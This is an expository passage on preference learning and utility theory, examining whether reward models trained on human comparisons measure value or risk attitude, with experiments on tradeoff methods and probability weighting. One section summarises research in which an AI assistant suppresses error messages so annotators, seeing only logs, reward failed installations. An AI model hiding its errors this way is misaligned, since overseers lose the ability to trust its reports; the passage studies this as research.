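Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj's reply that Rabin's problem applies to expected utility of wealth but not to expected utility of income. Their reply preserves the theory as a description of choices but gives up the usual explanation for the utility function's curvature, that a dollar means less to someone who has more of them. A reward learner that fits a utility curve to choices between small gambles would be wrong to interpret that curve as the value of wealth.

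Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, show that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Rabin proposes loss aversion as the explanation. Suppose a person weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains and everything else is linear. For an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100, the possible gain counts for 100 and the possible loss for 112.50, so the person declines. A hundred such bets together have an expected gain of 5,000 dollars and only a 1 in 2,300 chance of an overall loss, and the same person would gladly take them. Rabin adds that people tend to judge risky choices one at a time, so someone may refuse the bet on each of 100 days but accept all 100 bets as a single offer.

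## What a reward model's scale measures

The tradeoff method needs exact indifferences, which annotators aren't asked to give. They mark one of two answers, often disagree with each other, and might choose differently next week. Reward learning uses this inconsistency. In the Bradley–Terry model, the share of people who choose A over B determines how far apart the two rewards are, so the distances between rewards are meaningful even though nobody has compared lotteries. The trained system then uses those distances to decide which gambles to take.

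### Distances from disagreement

The idea comes from nineteenth-century psychology, where researchers measured sensations by how often people confused them. The economist Gérard Debreu applied it to preferences in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Write $P(a,b)$ for the chance that a person picks $a$ over $b$. Debreu's main condition is that $a$ beats $b$ at least as reliably as $c$ beats $d$ exactly when $a$ beats $c$ at least as reliably as $b$ beats $d$. If the set of options is also rich enough, there is a scale $s$ with

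$$P(a,b) \ge P(c,d) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s(a) - s(b) \ge s(c) - s(d)$$

and the scale is unique up to its unit and zero point. Debreu's proof does not need any lotteries. The distances mean only that people choose more reliably between options that lie further apart.

The Bradley–Terry model adds a particular curve, the logistic one. Turning its formula around gives the distance directly:

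$$\beta\,[r(A) - r(B)] = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1 - P(A \succ B)}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the reward gap is 1 if 73 percent of annotators pick A. If every annotator picks A, no finite gap is large enough to match the data. The training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the gap's final size depends on details such as when the developers stop training.

The choice of curve matters most when one option is preferred almost every time. Suppose people prefer A to B 73 percent of the time and B to C 99.9 percent of the time. On the logistic curve, the reward gap between B and C is 6.9 times the gap between A and B. On the normal curve, which statisticians also use for paired comparisons, it is 5.0 times. Suppose a system that maximizes expected reward can have B for certain or take a gamble with an 85 percent chance of A and a 15 percent chance of C. It would choose B with rewards from the logistic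 curve and the gamble with rewards from the normal curve.

Large datasets rarely contain these shares. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that strength of preference is hard to infer from choices when annotators see each comparison only once, as is typical in large-scale RLHF. The neural network has to estimate the missing shares from other pairs it treats as similar.

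### Using the scale for gambles

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers to a medical question. A is correct and clear, B is correct but clumsy, and C contains a mistake that many annotators overlook. Annotators prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and B to C just as often. If $\beta = 1$ and C's reward is set to 0, B's reward is 1 and A's is 2.

Now the system must choose between B for sure and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. The gamble has an expected reward of $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, and B has a reward of 1, so the system gambles. It would gamble whenever the chance of A was above one half.

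A person whose choices between lotteries follow expected utility might assign utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 to answers A, B and C. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.6, so this person prefers B and would gamble only if the chance of A were above 90 percent. These utilities are compatible with the 73 percent shares, because the person may overlook the mistake in C a quarter of the time and still regard it as serious.

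The two scales agree if the probability of choosing one option over another is a logistic function of the difference in their expected utilities, with the same $\beta$ for every pair. If this person chose A over B 73 percent of the time, $\beta$ would then have to be 10, and they would have to choose B over C about 99.99 percent of the time.

Developers could test the assumption by asking annotators to choose between the gamble and B. The learned rewards imply that annotators will choose the gamble 55 percent of the time. If nearly everyone chooses B, the scale is wrong for lotteries.

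Language-model training uses the distances even when no gamble is involved. The standard objective, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a known solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

If the starting model gives the three answers equally often and $\tau = 1$, the trained model gives B 24 percent of the time with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. It gives B 42 percent of the time with the person's own utilities, rescaled to the same range as 2, 1.8 and 0.

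### What makes annotators waver

People often agree about things that hardly matter. If two answers are identical except for a typo, nearly everyone picks the clean one. If 99.9 percent do, the typo lowers an answer's score by 6.9 points. An error in a drug's dosage that a quarter of annotators miss lowers it by only 1 point. Unless direct comparisons between the two flaws correct this, the system will prefer an answer with the wrong dosage to one with a typo.

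A 73 percent share may also come from a crowd in which 73 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The reward gap then measures how many people hold each view, not how much any of them cares.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that pooling annotators can even reverse the sign of a reward. In one version of its example, 70 percent of annotators rate an answer 1 point above the alternative and 30 percent rate it 10 points below, so the average is 2.3 points below. But the first group chooses the answer 73 percent of the time and the second group almost never does, so it is chosen 51 percent of the time overall, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a slightly positive reward. A stronger objection from the minority would barely change this result, because they already almost never choose the answer.

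Aouad and colleagues derive the weights behind this result for rewards that are linear in an answer's features, where those features follow a normal distribution. Each annotator counts in proportion to the average variance of their choices, so the learner gives confident people the least weight. Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with one that rewards only predicting the majority's choice. This loss recovers the order of the average utilities if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. On simulated people modelled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 percent.

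Even a correct average would combine utilities measured in different units, because the Bradley–Terry model measures each person's utilities relative to that person's own noise. Under this model, someone who clicks carelessly is indistinguishable from someone who pays attention but doesn't care much either way.

### What the identification theorems assume

Skalse and colleagues work out what can be learned from perfect data of this kind. They assume that annotators compare every possible pair of trajectories infinitely many times, judging by total discounted reward with Bradley–Terry noise and a known $\beta$. The comparisons then determine each trajectory's total up to a constant, but they do not fully determine the rewards of single steps. A learner can add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the system leaves. This change, called potential shaping,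 does not affect the comparisons because the bonuses cancel along the way. If annotators also compare fragments of any length, including single steps and empty fragments, the comparisons fully determine the step rewards.

Comparisons of lotteries over full trajectories leave the same ambiguity in the reward function as noisy comparisons of the trajectories themselves, and they also leave its unit undetermined. Noisy comparisons are therefore slightly more informative in theory. This is because, in this theory, a single function, the total reward, determines both how often annotators err and which lotteries they prefer. If errors and lottery choices follow different scales, each kind of data recovers its own scale, and the theorems give no reason to expect the two to match.

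Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends on the exact form of the noise. If annotators err on 10 percent of questions, regardless of how much better one trajectory is than the other, they always choose the better one 90 percent of the time. The choice rates then contain no information about the size of the difference.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a small gamble to prove that comparisons based on summed reward can fail to identify the rewards when they contain no noise. A safe action gives a reward of 0, while a risky action gives a win half the time and a reward of −10 otherwise. Annotators comparing the three possible outcomes rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action averages 0.5 if the win is worth 11 and −0.5 if it is worth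 9, so a learner can match every comparison and still choose the wrong action.

In principle, logistic noise would distinguish a win worth 11 from one worth 9. With $\beta = 1$, annotators would wrongly choose the safe outcome over the win once in about 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in about 8,000 if it is worth 9. Nobody could collect enough data to see that difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, they would choose the win 75 percent of the time if it is worth 11 and 71 percent if it is worth 9, and about a thousand comparisons would usually be enough to tell which. Distances are therefore easier to measure with erratic annotators than with careful ones, provided that their errors follow the logistic formula.

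Knox and colleagues suggest that annotators judge decisions instead of results. In their model, a clip's regret is how much less reward its actions can be expected to earn than the best available actions. If the win is worth 11, the risky action has no regret even when it loses, and the safe action has a regret of 0.5. Annotators who judge by regret therefore prefer both risky clips to the safe one. If the win is worth 9, they prefer the safe clip. Knox and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this kind always identify the best policies, whether or not the comparisons are noisy.

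Such annotators are in effect comparing lotteries, since they have to weigh the win against the loss before they answer. The model assumes that they do this by expected reward. Someone who turns down a 50-50 bet to win 11 or lose 10, as in Rabin's example, will prefer the safe clip, so the learned reward for the win will be less than 10 because it includes their caution. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward, but their task had no random outcomes. They suspect that people can judge either by decisions or by results, and that training or the interface influences which they do.

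Even the zero point of the scale can matter. If clips have equal length, adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change how they compare. But it can change what a robot does. A robot that gets −1 per step hurries to its goal, and if the constant turns this into +1, the robot stays away from the goal to keep collecting reward. Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed rewards failed badly in their grid worlds unless they corrected for this.

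### Decisions made under uncertainty

Researchers can also learn from decisions that people make in the course of their work. Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, take the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $q$ be the probability of a heart attack given the test results. Treating a healthy patient costs $c$, and missing a heart attack costs $1 - c$. The doctor should treat if the expected cost of doing so is no higher than that of waiting:

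$$(1-q)\,c \;\le\; q\,(1-c), \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q \ge c$$

The probability at which the doctor starts to treat therefore reveals how the doctor trades off the two mistakes. If tests were perfect, every doctor would treat the sick and send the healthy home, and $c$ would remain unknown however many decisions we observed. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to find $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, is at most

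$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients are spread evenly over all probabilities, so that $p_c = 1$, then 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence.

Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to doctors who make the best use of only part of the evidence, such as blood pressure and heart rate. Under further conditions, it holds even if the observer doesn't know which part the doctor uses. The theorems require that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the decision-maker minimises expected loss. Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory to later work.

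That second assumption greatly affects the answer. If a doctor starts treating at a 10 percent probability of a heart attack, the observer concludes that a missed heart attack is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. But if the doctor weights probabilities according to Tversky and Kahneman's curve for losses, the 10 percent chance gets a weight of 0.17 and the 90 percent chance a weight of 0.77, so the same threshold implies a ratio of about 4.6.

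Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two parts explicitly. They give the learner the reward and ask it to find the person's risk attitude. In their model a person acts to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,U\!\left(\textstyle\sum_t r_t\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is an increasing function that bends downward for someone who avoids risk. This allows a person's choices to depend on what they have earned so far. Someone with 1,000 euros in hand may take a gamble on 150 euros or nothing over a sure 50, while someone with nothing takes the 50. Among 15 lab members who described what they would do in a five-step task, 10 let their choices depend on past earnings.

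If nothing is random, $U$ has no effect on choices. In a single random environment, many different versions of $U$ usually fit a person's behavior equally well. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two such versions can recommend entirely different actions once the odds or the rewards change. They also prove that $U$ becomes unique if the learner sees all the best policies for every possible set of odds and rewards, which is far more than anyone could collect. They describe learning $r$ and $U$ together as the most interesting and challenging version of the problem, and leave it open. (Other researchers have fitted both parts at once, under different models of behavior.)

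Because $U$ is applied to a sum of rewards, such a learner can compare the sizes of rewards without using gambles. If a person finds two small deliveries exactly as good as one large one when no risk is involved, the large delivery has twice the reward of a small one. Gambles over deliveries can then reveal $U$. But a bend in $U$, like one in $u$, may reflect either a dislike of risk or less interest in each further delivery. The method also can't be used when annotators judge a chatbot answer as a whole, because there are no separate steps to add up.

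A learner that assumes nothing about how people choose is even worse off. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner inferring both a person's goals and their decision process from the same behavior cannot rule out absurd explanations, even by preferring simple ones. For example, someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who hates that goal and always makes the choice that is worst by their own standards. The learner therefore needs some assumption about the decision process that does not come from the data.

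### Annotators who can't see everything

Annotators may face a lottery even when nobody shows them one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study people who judge an AI assistant by an incomplete record of its work. In their main example the assistant installs software, and the annotator sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so a log without errors may hide a failed installation. Lang and colleagues assume that annotators estimate what probably happened and score the log by the average reward over those possibilities:

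$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\beta\,\big[\,\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o] - \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid o']\,\big]\big)$$

Here $o$ and $o'$ are two logs, $G$ is the total reward of what really happened, and $B$ is the annotator's belief. Standard RLHF assumes the annotator saw everything, so it rewards logs that look good. If annotators are too trusting, the assistant learns to hide its errors.

Some ambiguity can remain even when the learner knows exactly what annotators believe. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the choices determine only the average of the rewards for these two cases, weighted by the annotator's belief. A learner can assign any reward to success with suppressed messages if it adjusts the other reward to match. In a second example, about installing a different program, the choices fully determine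 the total reward. Lang and colleagues ran four simulated tests on these examples, in which standard RLHF never found the best policy and a learner that knew the annotators' beliefs found it three times. They also prove that, if no ambiguity remains, small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the total reward.

But the model does not represent risk attitudes. Suppose an annotator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the installation worked, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The log should then score 8, its expected reward. If the annotator instead weights the probability by Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains, the 80 percent counts as 61 percent and the log scores 6.1. An annotator who applied no such weighting but thought success only 61 percent likely would give the same score. The learner could distinguish the two only with separate information about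 their beliefs.

### Adding lotteries to a noisy model

One response to these problems is to show annotators lotteries and estimate a risk parameter together with the noise. The simplest model feeds the difference in expected utility into the logistic curve. Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester showed in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that in models of this type, which economists commonly use, increasing a person's risk aversion beyond a certain point makes them more likely to choose the riskier option.

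The effect appears in the earlier choice between 30 dollars for sure and an even chance of 100 dollars. The table uses $u(x) = x^a$ and $\beta = 1$. Risk aversion increases from top to bottom.

| Exponent $a$ | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.576 | 30 dollars | 50% |
| 0.46 | 22 dollars | 35% |
| 0.3 | 10 dollars | 31% |
| 0.1 | 10 cents | 35% |

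As $a$ falls, the utilities of 30 and 100 dollars both shrink towards 1, while the noise stays the same. Eventually the differences between options are small relative to the noise, and choices become more random. A person who takes the gamble 35 percent of the time could therefore value it at 22 dollars or at 10 cents. If someone takes it only 5 percent of the time, no exponent fits unless $\beta$ also rises.

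Apesteguia and Ballester recommend putting the noise into the risk attitude. The person's exponent then varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the gamble whenever it is above 0.576. As the whole distribution of exponents shifts downward, the person takes the gamble less and less often. Rescaling utility so that 100 dollars always counts as 1 also helps in this example. The same observed choices give different estimates of risk attitude depending on where the analyst puts the noise.

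### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so decision times could provide a separate measure of how far apart the options are. Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer developed this idea in *Time Will Tell* (2021). Choice shares alone can mislead about which option a person prefers. Someone might choose A 60 percent of the time, when it seems slightly better, and B 40 percent of the time, when it seems much better, so that B has the higher average utility. *Time Will Tell* assumes that decisions are faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the noise. It proves that if the person has chosen A at least as often as B by every possible deadline, A's average utility is at least as high as B's.

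ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, applies the idea to reward models. It ranks comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. Because some people are slower than others, it ranks times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61 to 83 percent of the data.

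Response times did not help on real comparisons of chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four judgments for each pair of answers. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured any link between response time and strength of preference. Using workers' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on a separate test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Using agreement among the four judgments raised it by 3.0 points. Agreement more directly measures the share of judgments favoring each answer, which the Bradley–Terry model already relies on, so it has the same weakness as a guide to choices between gambles.

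Response times could at best provide a strength-of-preference utility, a scale of how much better one sure outcome is than another. That would be useful for the 30-dollar person. If each further dollar matters less to them, they should take longer to choose 100 dollars over 90 than 40 over 30. If they value all dollars equally and are merely pessimistic about gambles, the two choices should take equally long. But almost anyone will choose immediately in both cases, because the larger sum is obvious.

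## Experiments that measured utility and probability weighting separately

Response times are an indirect clue to how much better one sure outcome is than another. Experimenters can also ask people directly and compare their answers with the utilities that the tradeoff method infers from their choices between gambles. Most experiments that did this used a few dozen students and imaginary stakes, so their results are easier to trust for groups than for individuals.

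### Years of life and money

Wakker and Deneffe tried the tradeoff method on people in the paper that introduced it. Participants imagined that they had one of two diseases, couldn't tell which, and had to choose an operation immediately. With disease 1, the usual operation would give them 5 more years of life and a new operation would give them 2. With disease 2, the usual operation would give them 6 years, and participants said how many years the new one would have to give for the two operations to be equally good overall. The average answer was 11.3. Each person's answer then replaced the 6 years in the next question, and this continued for four steps.

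Participants never learned the exact odds. The experimenters told them that about 66 percent of older people with these symptoms had disease 1, and that the figure was probably lower for people their own age. The analysis included 41 of the 54 students and medical residents who took part. It excluded nine who gave faulty or incomplete answers and four for whom no number of years was high enough to make the final pair of operations equally good.

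The average chain was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps grew from 5.3 years to 8.4, so later years added less utility than earlier ones. If 6 years has a utility of 0 and 31.5 years has a utility of 1, then 11.3, 17.0 and 23.1 years have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

Wakker and Deneffe then measured the same people's utilities in two older ways. They asked for certainty equivalents, starting with a gamble that gave an even chance of 6 years or the top of the person's own chain. Expected utility predicts an answer at the middle of the chain, which averaged 17.0 years, but the average answer was 15.2 years. They also asked 20 of the 41 people for probability equivalents, meaning the chance of the best outcome that makes a gamble between the best and worst outcomes exactly as good as a given sure outcome. For the first amount in the chain, expected utility predicts 0.25, but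 the mean answer was 0.535. Fourteen of the 20 answered above the prediction at all three points in the chain, and nobody answered at or below it at all three.

In a second experiment, 36 finance researchers and economics students answered questions about large investments whose returns depended on an election. The table compares the averages. In the first two rows, each number shows where an amount falls between the bottom (0) and the top (1) of a person's chain. More cautious people have lower numbers in the second row and higher numbers in the third.

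| Measure | Life years | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Tradeoff amounts with utilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.23, 0.46, 0.70 | 0.24, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Certainty equivalents that should have the same utilities | 0.18, 0.39, 0.63 | 0.22, 0.46, 0.70 |
| Probability equivalents of the three tradeoff amounts | 0.54, 0.70, 0.88 | 0.36, 0.56, 0.79 |

By both older measures, people were significantly more cautious about years of life than about money. Expected utility can explain this only with a more sharply curved $u$ for life years. But the tradeoff amounts, which probability weighting can't distort, are almost the same in the two experiments, with no significant differences. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that the extra caution came from larger departures from expected utility. A reward learner that assumed expected utility would have underestimated how much people care about additional years.

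The comparison is limited because different people answered the two sets of questions and because the curves could have differed over other ranges of years or money. Wakker and Deneffe themselves call the similarity a coincidence. Nine people in the first experiment and seven in the second gave chains with exactly equal steps. Their utility may be linear, or they may have added the same number each time because it was easy. If they took that shortcut, the average chain could understate how curved $u$ is.

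### Certainty equivalents and probability equivalents

Under expected utility, certainty equivalents and probability equivalents measure the same $u$, and differ only in whether the person supplies the sure amount or the probability. But in 1985 John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker found that probability equivalents gave systematically higher utilities than certainty equivalents.

Probability weighting can account for part of this gap. If the tradeoff figure is correct, the mean answer of 53.5 percent in the life-years experiment must have had a weight of only 0.25. Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains gives it a weight of 0.44, which explains about a third of the difference between 0.535 and 0.25. Wakker and Deneffe suggest that people also pay extra attention to whichever number they have to fill in, a bias caused by the question format.

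Loss aversion is another candidate, and Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, build it into the calculation. In a probability-equivalent question the sure outcome stays fixed while the odds change, so people may start to think of it as already theirs. Let $U$ be its utility, on a scale where the gamble's two outcomes have utilities of 0 and 1. Winning the gamble is then a gain of $1 - U$ and losing it a loss of $U$. If losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains, indifference means

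$$w^{+}(p)\,(1 - U) = \lambda\, w^{-}(1-p)\,U, \quad\text{so}\quad U = \frac{w^{+}(p)}{w^{+}(p) + \lambda\, w^{-}(1-p)}$$

With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the average answer of 0.535 corresponds to a utility of 0.31, close to the tradeoff method's 0.25. The next two averages, 0.698 and 0.875, correspond to utilities of 0.42 and 0.61, compared with 0.50 and 0.75 under the tradeoff method, so the correction is too large for these two answers.

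In a certainty-equivalent question, only the sure amount changes, so it makes a poor reference point. If people instead judge amounts relative to the gamble's worst outcome, the question contains no losses and $\lambda$ drops out.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this reasoning on 65 economics students in Murcia, who valued two states of poor health using five types of question, each in a separate session at least a week after the previous one. The table gives the median answers about 24 years in the milder state, which involves some trouble with walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. The last column gives the utility of the state on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), assuming that expected utility holds and every year counts equally. The other outcome of each gamble is death.

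| Question | Median answer | Implied utility |
|---|---|---|
| Which chance of 24 healthy years is as good as 24 years in the state for sure? | 68% | 0.68 |
| How many years in the state for sure are as good as that chance of 24 healthy years? | 27 years | 0.60 |
| How many healthy years, at that same chance, are as good as 24 years in the state for sure? | 28 years | 0.79 |
| Which chance of 24 healthy years is as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in the state? | 17% | 0.49 |
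| How many healthy years, at a 35% chance, are as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in the state? | 11 years | 0.46 |

So the measured utility of one health state ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, depending on the question. The three questions with a sure option gave higher values than the two that compared gambles with each other. Hospitals and health agencies use such numbers to decide which treatments are worth paying for.

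Two health states, three durations and ten pairs of methods gave 60 comparisons. Under expected utility with every year valued equally, 44 showed a significant disagreement. Allowing later years to count for less left 45. Prospect theory reduced the number to 33 with Tversky and Kahneman's published estimates, and to 15 with parameters fitted to the students' own answers.

The drop from 44 to 33 is the more convincing improvement, because the estimates came from other people and other outcomes. For the drop to 15, Bleichrodt and colleagues searched for four parameters per person to reconcile five utilities, and there were still about a third as many disagreements as under expected utility. They also had to assume a reference point for each method. For three methods they tried several and chose death because it fitted best.

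The fitted parameters suggest a further problem. Under prospect theory, $w$ is a property of the person and should not depend on what is at stake. But for the milder state, the median $\gamma$ for gains fell from 0.93 to 0.79 to 0.73 as the duration rose from 13 to 24 to 38 years, and it fell in the same way for the worse state. Either people weight probabilities differently when more years are at stake, or the fitted weighting curve partly reflected something other than probability weighting.

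### A value scale measured without risk

The tradeoff method removes probability weights from $u$, but $u$ could still contain some dislike of risk, so these experiments don't establish that it measures value. To find out whether it does, a researcher needs a measure of value that doesn't involve risk.

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, made this comparison with 47 economics students near Paris. The students first answered tradeoff questions about gambles with a one-third chance of the better outcome. Their answers formed a six-step chain of amounts starting at 5,000 French francs, roughly 830 dollars. In another part of the session, they judged strength of preference. A student whose first step went from 5,000 to 8,000 francs, for example, had to find the amount that improved on 8,000 by as much as 8,000 improved on 5,000.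 These judgments, which involved no gambles or choices between outcomes, give a strength-of-preference utility.

The table shows the average amounts in francs. The two methods share the first two amounts by design.

| Utility | 0 | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeoffs between gambles | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
| Strength of preference | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

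None of the five differences between the rows is significant. The $u$ from gambles was, if anything, slightly less curved than the scale from riskless judgments, whereas it should have been more curved if it had contained an additional dislike of risk.

Agreement between two measures could mean that the students used the same shortcut for both. Abdellaoui and colleagues considered this after the first 13 students and gave the remaining 34 two more sets of questions, which asked for certainty equivalents. The better outcome had a one-third chance in one set and a two-thirds chance in the other. Earlier studies had found that people on average give a one-third chance a weight of about one third, but a two-thirds chance a weight of only about 0.51. Gambles with a one-third chance should therefore reveal $u$ with little distortion.

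The utilities from gambles at one third agreed with the other two scales (F = 0.54, p = 0.58). The F statistic compares the differences between methods with those that chance would produce, and values near or below 1 are unremarkable. Adding the gambles at two thirds, analyzed by expected utility, raised F to 6.39 (p = 0.001). Expected utility predicts a certainty equivalent of about 18,000 francs, the fourth step of the chain, for a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the top amount and 5,000 francs otherwise. The students' average was 13,329 francs. Giving the two-thirds chance a weight of 0.51 lowers the prediction to about 14,500 francs, which no longer differs significantly from the students' average. With this weight, all four methods agreed (F = 0.63, p = 0.6).

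This result is the closest thing to direct evidence that people have a scale of value apart from their attitude to risk. Expected utility uses one curve for both, so choices between gambles alone cannot show whether that curve measures value. In this experiment, a scale built from judgments without any risk matched the $u$ from gambles after correcting for probability weighting. The weight of 0.51 came from earlier experiments, so nobody had tuned it to produce the match. Abdellaoui and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder, which found a similar agreement for the share of time a person suffers from migraine.

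The tradeoff and strength-of-preference questions may be less independent than they look. To answer a tradeoff question, a person decides whether the improvement from one amount to the next makes up for a fixed loss elsewhere. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people do this by judging strength of preference, and they therefore find the agreement between the two methods unsurprising. On this view, the tradeoff method works because it gets people to think about value while choosing between gambles. The certainty equivalents use a different format, so they are the more demanding part of the test.

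Failing to find a difference also does not show that there is none. The last amount in the strength-of-preference chain was on average 3,351 francs above its counterpart. Judging by the reported p-values, the data are also consistent with a true gap of 7,000 francs, about a quarter of the amount. Abdellaoui and colleagues argue that the students put too much weight on the first two amounts, which served as the reference throughout, and that this would shift the later amounts upward without changing the curvature much. Their comparisons of fitted curves, which test curvature directly, found no difference either. But the fitted exponents varied so widely between students (for strength of preference, the median was 0.64 and the standard deviation 2.04) that these comparisons could have detected only a large difference.

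The agreement is between group averages. Abdellaoui and colleagues analyzed the students individually too, but they found nothing significant and left those results out, noting that such tests would need considerably more data. They also gave every student the same weight of 0.51. For a system that serves one person, the experiment is therefore weak evidence, because a student far more pessimistic than average and one far less pessimistic could cancel out.

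The money was imaginary too, and each student received a flat 150 francs for taking part. Abdellaoui and colleagues had little alternative, because utility is close to linear for sums a laboratory can afford to pay. They cite surveys of earlier experiments in which real payments did not greatly change simple choices. Bleichrodt and colleagues, who asked students to evaluate imaginary illnesses, add that real payments tend to make answers less variable.

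### Estimates of the weighting curve

In an experiment published in 2000, Abdellaoui took 40 people through a tradeoff chain, then used further questions to measure $w$ for each person, without assuming a formula for utility or $w$. Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto published a similar experiment on health outcomes, with 51 people, in the same year.

*A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2010) collects these estimates with many others. The table expresses them as values of $\gamma$ in Tversky and Kahneman's formula and adds the weights that the formula gives. A person who did not distort probabilities would have a $\gamma$ of 1 and weights of 0.33 and 0.67.

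| Experiment | Outcomes | $\gamma$ for gains | Weight of a 1/3 chance | Weight of a 2/3 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | Money | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Abdellaoui (2000) | Money | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000) | Health | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Bleichrodt and colleagues (2007) | Health | 0.73 to 0.95 | 0.34 to 0.35 | 0.58 to 0.66 |

In all the experiments, people gave a one-third chance roughly its true weight and a two-thirds chance too little, but the size of the shortfall varied. The health results also conflict. Wakker and Deneffe found larger departures from expected utility for life years than for money, whereas the Murcia students showed less probability weighting than people usually do with money. One reason may be that the 2007 analysis gave loss aversion its own parameter, which would account for some of the caution otherwise attributed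 to $w$.

Kpegli, Corgnet and Zylbersztejn (2020), in *All at Once!*, reanalyzed Tversky and Kahneman's original data, assuming a formula for $u$ but not for $w$. They confirmed loss aversion but found less probability weighting than Tversky and Kahneman had.

That is safer than assuming formulas for both curves because, as Booij and colleagues explain, a wrong formula for one curve also distorts the estimate of the other. The exponents of $u$ for gains in their collection range from 0.22 to 1.01. Doubling a prize raises its utility by about 16 percent with the lowest exponent and roughly doubles it with the highest. Some of that spread reflects different people and tasks, but Booij and colleagues attribute most of it to differences in how researchers asked their questions and analyzed the answers.

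Booij and colleagues' own experiment, a representative internet survey of 1,935 members of the public, is the largest in this section. They used tradeoff questions to find $u$ before estimating $w$, and found $u$ much closer to linear than in studies that assume expected utility. Probability weighting had the familiar shape, so it is not limited to students. Some respondents, chosen at random, saw amounts ten times as large as the others did, and they found no evidence that this changed the weighting curve.

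The survey also shows that measuring utility and probability weighting separately can change a conclusion about values. Women were more cautious than men, as in many earlier studies, which had attributed the difference to a more curved $u$. Booij and colleagues found that the difference came mainly from women's stronger loss aversion and greater pessimism about getting the best outcome. A learner that assumed expected utility would have inferred that extra money matters less to women than to men.

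### Errors along the chain

Each question in a tradeoff chain starts from the previous answer, so a careless answer affects every later amount. Wakker and Deneffe estimated that the ninth answer would have about three times the error of the first, because the combined size of independent errors grows with the square root of their number.

Blavatskyy (2006), in *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions*, worked out what happens to the utilities themselves. Suppose that each answer is off by an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, measured on the scale of the gamble's value. After $n$ steps, the researcher sets the utility of the first amount to 0 and of the last to 1. The utility of the amount at step $i$ then has a variance of

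$$i\left(1 - \frac{i}{n}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{w(p)^2}$$

This is zero at both ends, because the researcher fixed those utilities, and largest in the middle. In a six-step chain with $w(p) = 1/3$, as in the Paris experiment, the middle amount has an error of about $3.7\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 2 percent of the utility range, the true utility of that amount is 0.5, give or take 0.07.

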